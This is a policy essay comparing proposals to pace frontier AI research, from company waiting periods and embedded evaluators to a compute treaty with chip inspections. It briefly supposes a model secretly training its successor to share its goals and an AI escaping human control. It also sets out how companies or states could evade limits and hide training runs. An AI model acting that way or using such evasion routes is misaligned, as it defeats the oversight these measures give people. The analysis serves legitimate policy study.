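In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would cover AI research inside companies as well as the models they sell. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. It discloses serious incidents and gives the sensitive details to outside evaluators or regulators.
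2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block a release or stop a company from training the model or using it internally.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
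5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

A company can adopt some of these policies on its own, such as assessing its own models. Making its American rivals do the same takes a law, and making Chinese companies do it takes an agreement with China. A wider agreement leaves fewer places where the research could continue, but more people have to accept it.

### What one company can do alone

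A risk assessment takes some staff time and barely slows research. It is most useful for internal models, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before any customer has used it (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). But a company that writes its own assessment can leave out whatever would alarm the public or help its rivals.

Embedded evaluators could check the assessment from inside the companies. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News, and Altman has said OpenAI will admit them too. The Chinese journalist 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* that a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-changing technology. Amodei replied that they could tell companies what speed they can keep up with, and that this could help set the limit.

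Evaluators would then restrain capability research as well as observe it, but only if companies obeyed them. Karpf doubts companies would do so without a threat of penalties. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even embedded evaluators may not be able to tell whether the work is safe. An evaluator who could not tell would have good grounds to ask for a halt. Without a law requiring it to comply, the company could refuse, though refusing would be embarrassing if the evaluator were free to publish the request.

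Anthropic used the delay of at least six weeks before its next training run to move staff to security and monitoring. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The number doesn't measure how serious the problems were, but the work partly answers Patel's question about what a pause would be for.

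Amodei expects good practices to spread through his race to the top. Mowshowitz, responding to the November essay, objects that this strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If so, bringing everyone up to Anthropic's standard does not justify speeding up the whole field. He also worries that job candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turn down. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

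The most a company could do alone is stop. Häggström supports this position, called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that destruction, whatever others do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

In the earlier example, where the nearest rival is three months behind, a leader that stopped would delay the first dangerous model by about three months. Häggström calculates that Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain 84 days over six generations of models, and considers that hopelessly short. By the same standard, the delay from one company stopping alone is also too short. The case for SURA therefore depends mostly on the awareness it would raise, or on the view that a company should not do such work even if others will.

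### Laws on testing and release

A federal law needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything the new Democratic majority passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

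States can act sooner than the federal government. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want states to be free to go further than federal law. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on frontier AI only where the federal law covers the same specific matter.

Amodei's proposals have become stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. Models above a set amount of training computation would have to undergo outside tests, and the government could block deployment if the tests showed unacceptable risks. In November he explicitly included internal training in the proposal. Parekh writes that this power, combined with limits on models that are too capable for their safeguards, comes close to a "license to train".

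A government could abuse such a power, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives companies a reason to worry. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. That would help, but a company whose models are out of date within months might win its appeal too late to benefit.

People also object that American rules would help China catch up. Amodei would combine them with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better security and a crackdown on distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills on chip exports and security. These measures could protect the lead while American companies slow down. But they may make China less willing to join an agreement, because its government could see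 them as an attempt to keep it behind.

Campaigners here can focus their moral arguments on voters and legislators rather than on people inside a company. They still have to win support for a delay whose main benefit, if it works, is that a disaster does not happen.

### Limits on research and on risk

A government could set the pace by limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research, or by holding back models that are too capable for their safeguards. Amodei mentioned both methods in September. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second, because a company could then go faster by making its models safer.

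The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a limit under which a frontier company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. If the company now uses half for capability research, progress would fall to about a third of its present speed by Gan's square-root rule (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). If the safety work also advanced capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on capability research, the figure would be about 45 per cent.

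Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety work. It could still disguise capability research as safety research, but its rivals would then get the results too.

Leicht thinks companies could game limits on resources fairly easily. For example, a company could let an outside firm use its models to generate training data, count this as serving a customer, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. It also concedes that a fixed share causes most of the delay while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when the models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

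The project would prefer to limit the danger itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that limit would reach a 40 per cent combined risk after 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The project considers this an improvement only because, in its example, going at full speed brings a 75 per cent risk of AI takeover. It notes that American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

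A limit on risk would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even expensive ones. But assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for low figures. A government could also use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to every frontier company equally.

Leicht would combine limits on resources, safety tests and limits on the rate of progress, in that order. He expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians eventually. If nobody has prepared a careful rule by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two. This possibility matters even to people who think the public will never accept a slowdown, because one bad accident could create demand for a law before anyone has worked out how to write it.

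### Liability, data centres and antitrust

Liability affects capability research only if a company expects damages large enough to change its plans. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the law needs both liability and regulation. Moral argument can influence what judges and juries consider reasonable care, but usually after someone has been hurt.

Limits on data centres reduce the supply of chips for every purpose. If a company had a fifth fewer chips than it planned and cut all its activities equally, its research would slow by about 11 per cent under the square-root rule. But it might instead serve fewer customers and leave research alone, or build its data centres elsewhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. Supporters of pacing have a reason to agree, since American inspectors can enter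 a building in Ohio more easily than one in the Persian Gulf.

An antitrust exemption would let companies that already want to slow down together make a binding agreement, so it would help in an assurance game. It would not force anyone to slow down, and a company determined to race could refuse to sign. Moral argument would have to make companies willing to use the exemption, and the public would need some reason to trust that they were not using it to raise prices.

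### The waiting period

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period before a company can use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. He suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" in a passage of the November essay that Häggström reproduces, and would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

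annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how such a rule could work. When a company saves a version of a model that it may want to use, it sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. The waiting period starts then. Until it ends, staff may test that version for safety but may not use it for anything else, although they can continue training it. The hash lets the auditor check that the version the company eventually uses is the one it registered. In an emergency, the auditor could release a version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

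A company might try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them significant. Under annawang's version, the auditor compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up.

Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each AI model starts its research late, which delays its successors further, but the company meanwhile keeps using an older model that is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but he works for the AI Futures Project, so the two results are not independent. Four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

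The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If models' usefulness for research doubles every six months, the newest model is about 1.3 times as useful as one that is 60 days old and 2.8 times as useful as one that is nine months old. If usefulness doubles every three months, the figures are 1.6 and 8. The restriction therefore matters most if self-improvement becomes very fast, so people who do not expect that have less reason to oppose it.

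A long wait would have other benefits. The public would probably get to use a model before it helped design its successor, so outsiders would have time to find its faults. Companies would also wait longer before giving research work to a model that could secretly train its successor to share its goals.

Both versions of the rule restrict capability research directly, so competition is the greatest threat to them. Companies would also ask for exceptions for safety work. Moral argument could help enforce the rule as well as pass it, because the engineers who assign jobs to agents would be the first to know if their company broke it.

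### Three levels of international agreement

In his September essay, Amodei described several levels of agreement that the United States might reach with rivals such as China. The easiest, as ABC News reports, would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses", such as making biological weapons with AI or allowing users to do so. Governments have selfish reasons to sign, because terrorists could attack any country and signing would not require giving up a better model. Like most existing bans on uses, this one would not restrict capability research. It would be hard to apply to models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Moral argument has an advantage here because most people already find such weapons abhorrent.

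A harder agreement would have countries test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. That could delay a product, but it would slow research only if the tests also covered models that companies use internally. Military secrecy could defeat the agreement, because a good test of whether a model can break into computer systems also demonstrates a weapon, and neither government will want the other to watch. Each country could run the tests itself and share only the results, but then it would have to trust the other to report honestly.

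A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest policy to achieve. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

Nuclear arms control is a weaker precedent for an AI slowdown than it looks, partly because satellites can't detect algorithms the way they could count missile silos. Cheating could also bring larger gains. A country gained very little by secretly building a few extra missiles, but secretly letting its models improve themselves might give it an advantage that grew every week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's plan for a verified slowdown as "an extremely complex process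 of AI arms control", because well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all have to agree.

Supporters can reply that the preparations are complex, so governments should begin them now. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the verification techniques together. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline cannot verify anything, but each government could use it to show the other that it takes accidents seriously, which would help if both are in an assurance game.

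### Sanders's pause and ban

Sanders wants to stop the research itself through an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, enforced with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Tech Times UK. The bill he proposed with Representative Greg Casar also includes a "corporate death penalty", 龙 reports. Sanders wants to prevent superintelligence in other countries too, because an AI that escaped human control would endanger everyone.

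The threat of prison could deter executives whom damages would not, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders.

But a ban with such severe penalties needs to define superintelligence precisely. Sanders describes it as an artificial mind that can operate independently, beyond human control. A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit that description, and by the time it does, a prosecution may be too late. The law would have to forbid something officials can observe earlier, such as training above a set amount of computation or unsupervised research by AI agents.

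Amodei told CBS that a complete ban was the wrong direction because people would never get AI's medical breakthroughs. That objection is only partly fair, since doctors could keep using current models and a ban on superintelligence would prevent only cures that require it. The immediate pause is harder to defend on this point, because it would also hold back models better than today's but far short of superintelligence. Patel's worry about pausing too early also applies to the immediate pause.

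Trump's opposition makes the bill unlikely to become law while he is president, and an American ban that other countries ignored would delay progress in the field only until those countries caught up with the United States. For moral argument to get the bill passed, it would have to convince people that some research deserves a prison sentence, even though many of them expect AI to bring medical benefits. Making them uneasy about AI would not be enough.

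### A treaty on large training runs

Some proposals begin with an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further. It would halt dangerous advances in capability until developers could continue without risking catastrophe, though people could still use existing AI systems.

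Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so companies could not train new models at anything near the present scale.

A fixed limit would weaken over time if research on algorithms continued. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ after a little more than four years. The draft therefore also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

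### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Governments would not sign such a treaty unless they could check that others were obeying it. Chips are the easiest thing to check, because developers need large numbers of them and very few factories can make them. In outline, inspection could work like this:

1. Inspectors at the factories record the serial number and buyer of every new AI chip.
2. Each country declares the chips it already has. Inspectors compare its declaration with manufacturers' sales records and customs data, and investigate any gaps.
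3. Owners move their chips into registered data centres. The draft treaty would apply this rule to any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a model introduced in 2022.
4. Inspectors visit the data centres, choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of a large stock is missing, checking 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of discovering it.
5. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while much smaller groups can answer customers' questions. Inspectors can restrict the connections between groups, compare electricity use with the owner's records, and repeat a random part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result.
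6. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres by searching for unexplained electricity use, cooling equipment and heat. Employees can report hidden sites to the inspectors.
7. If the evidence suggests cheating, inspectors demand prompt access. A country that refuses could lose its supply of new chips or face other sanctions.

A country could cheat more easily on a low compute limit than on a high one. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a secret project would need about 32,000 H100s. With cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, enough electricity for more than 30,000 American homes. To complete 10²⁴ operations in the same time, the project would need only about 320 chips, which would use about half a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.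 Newer chips would make both sites smaller.

A strict limit would therefore prevent more of the dangerous research but would be harder to enforce. The rule on small groups of chips partly solves this problem. Sixteen H100s outside the system would need about five years for 10²⁴ operations. To finish sooner, a cheat would have to collect chips from many owners or divert them from a registered site, and either would give inspectors another chance to notice.

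The Soviet Union hid dozens of biological weapons facilities after signing a treaty against them, which is a warning against relying on declarations. A large data centre is harder to disguise than a biological laboratory because it uses so much electricity. Research on algorithms is easier to hide than either, since it can look like ordinary programming and small experiments need few chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and examine some of their work, but they would miss a good deal.

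Moral argument could contribute most to the treaty where violations are hardest for inspectors to detect. A researcher who considered the forbidden work wrong might report it or refuse to do it, as Joy hoped scientists would. But fewer researchers would report violations in countries that punish whistleblowers, so the treaty would protect people least against secretive governments.

The other serious objection, raised by Hodak, is that a ban on training would require a surveillance state. Supporters of a ban can answer this fairly well for chips, because sixteen H100s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so inspectors could ignore almost everyone's laptop and most small businesses. The ban on research would be more intrusive, because governments would have to decide which ideas people may work on and then watch the people most likely to have them. A treaty limited to chips and training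 would intrude less, but its limits would have to become stricter as algorithms improved.

### The options compared

The table begins with steps that one company can take and ends with measures that need most of the world's AI powers.

| Option | Who must act | Does it reach capability research? | What could defeat it | What moral argument adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessments | One company | No, but others learn about it | The company leaves out bad news | Staff who insist on honesty |
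| Embedded evaluators | One company, or Congress for all | Only if companies must obey them | Commercial pressure to ignore them | Public embarrassment for a company that refuses |
| Stopping alone | One company | Yes | Rivals do the work instead | The main reason to do it |
| Limits on data centres | Towns and states | Partly, by reducing the supply of chips | Companies build elsewhere | Some votes, though most concern other harms |
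| Liability | Courts and legislatures | Indirectly | Harm too large for a company to pay for | A stricter idea of reasonable care |
| Antitrust exemption | Congress and the president | Only if companies use it | A company that prefers to race | Willingness to use it |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block | Congress and the president | Yes, if it covers internal training | A veto, or political abuse | Support from voters |
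| Limits on research computing power or on risk | Congress and the president | Yes | Gaming, or bad estimates of risk | Support from voters, and honest assessors |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Congress and the president | Yes, but the delay is short | Investors and foreign competition | Engineers who report violations |
| International ban on narrow uses | The United States, China and others | No | Secret violations and published weights | Existing horror of such weapons |
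| Joint testing before release | The same countries | Only if it covers internal models | Military secrecy | Some trust in each other's motives |
| International speed limit | The same countries | Yes | Cheating that nobody can see | Belief that the danger is shared |
| Sanders's pause and ban | Congress and the president, then other countries | Yes | A veto, or research abroad | Belief that the research is a serious wrong |
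| Treaty on large training runs | The United States, China and other countries with many chips | Yes | Distrust, hidden sites and better algorithms | Refusals and reports from researchers |
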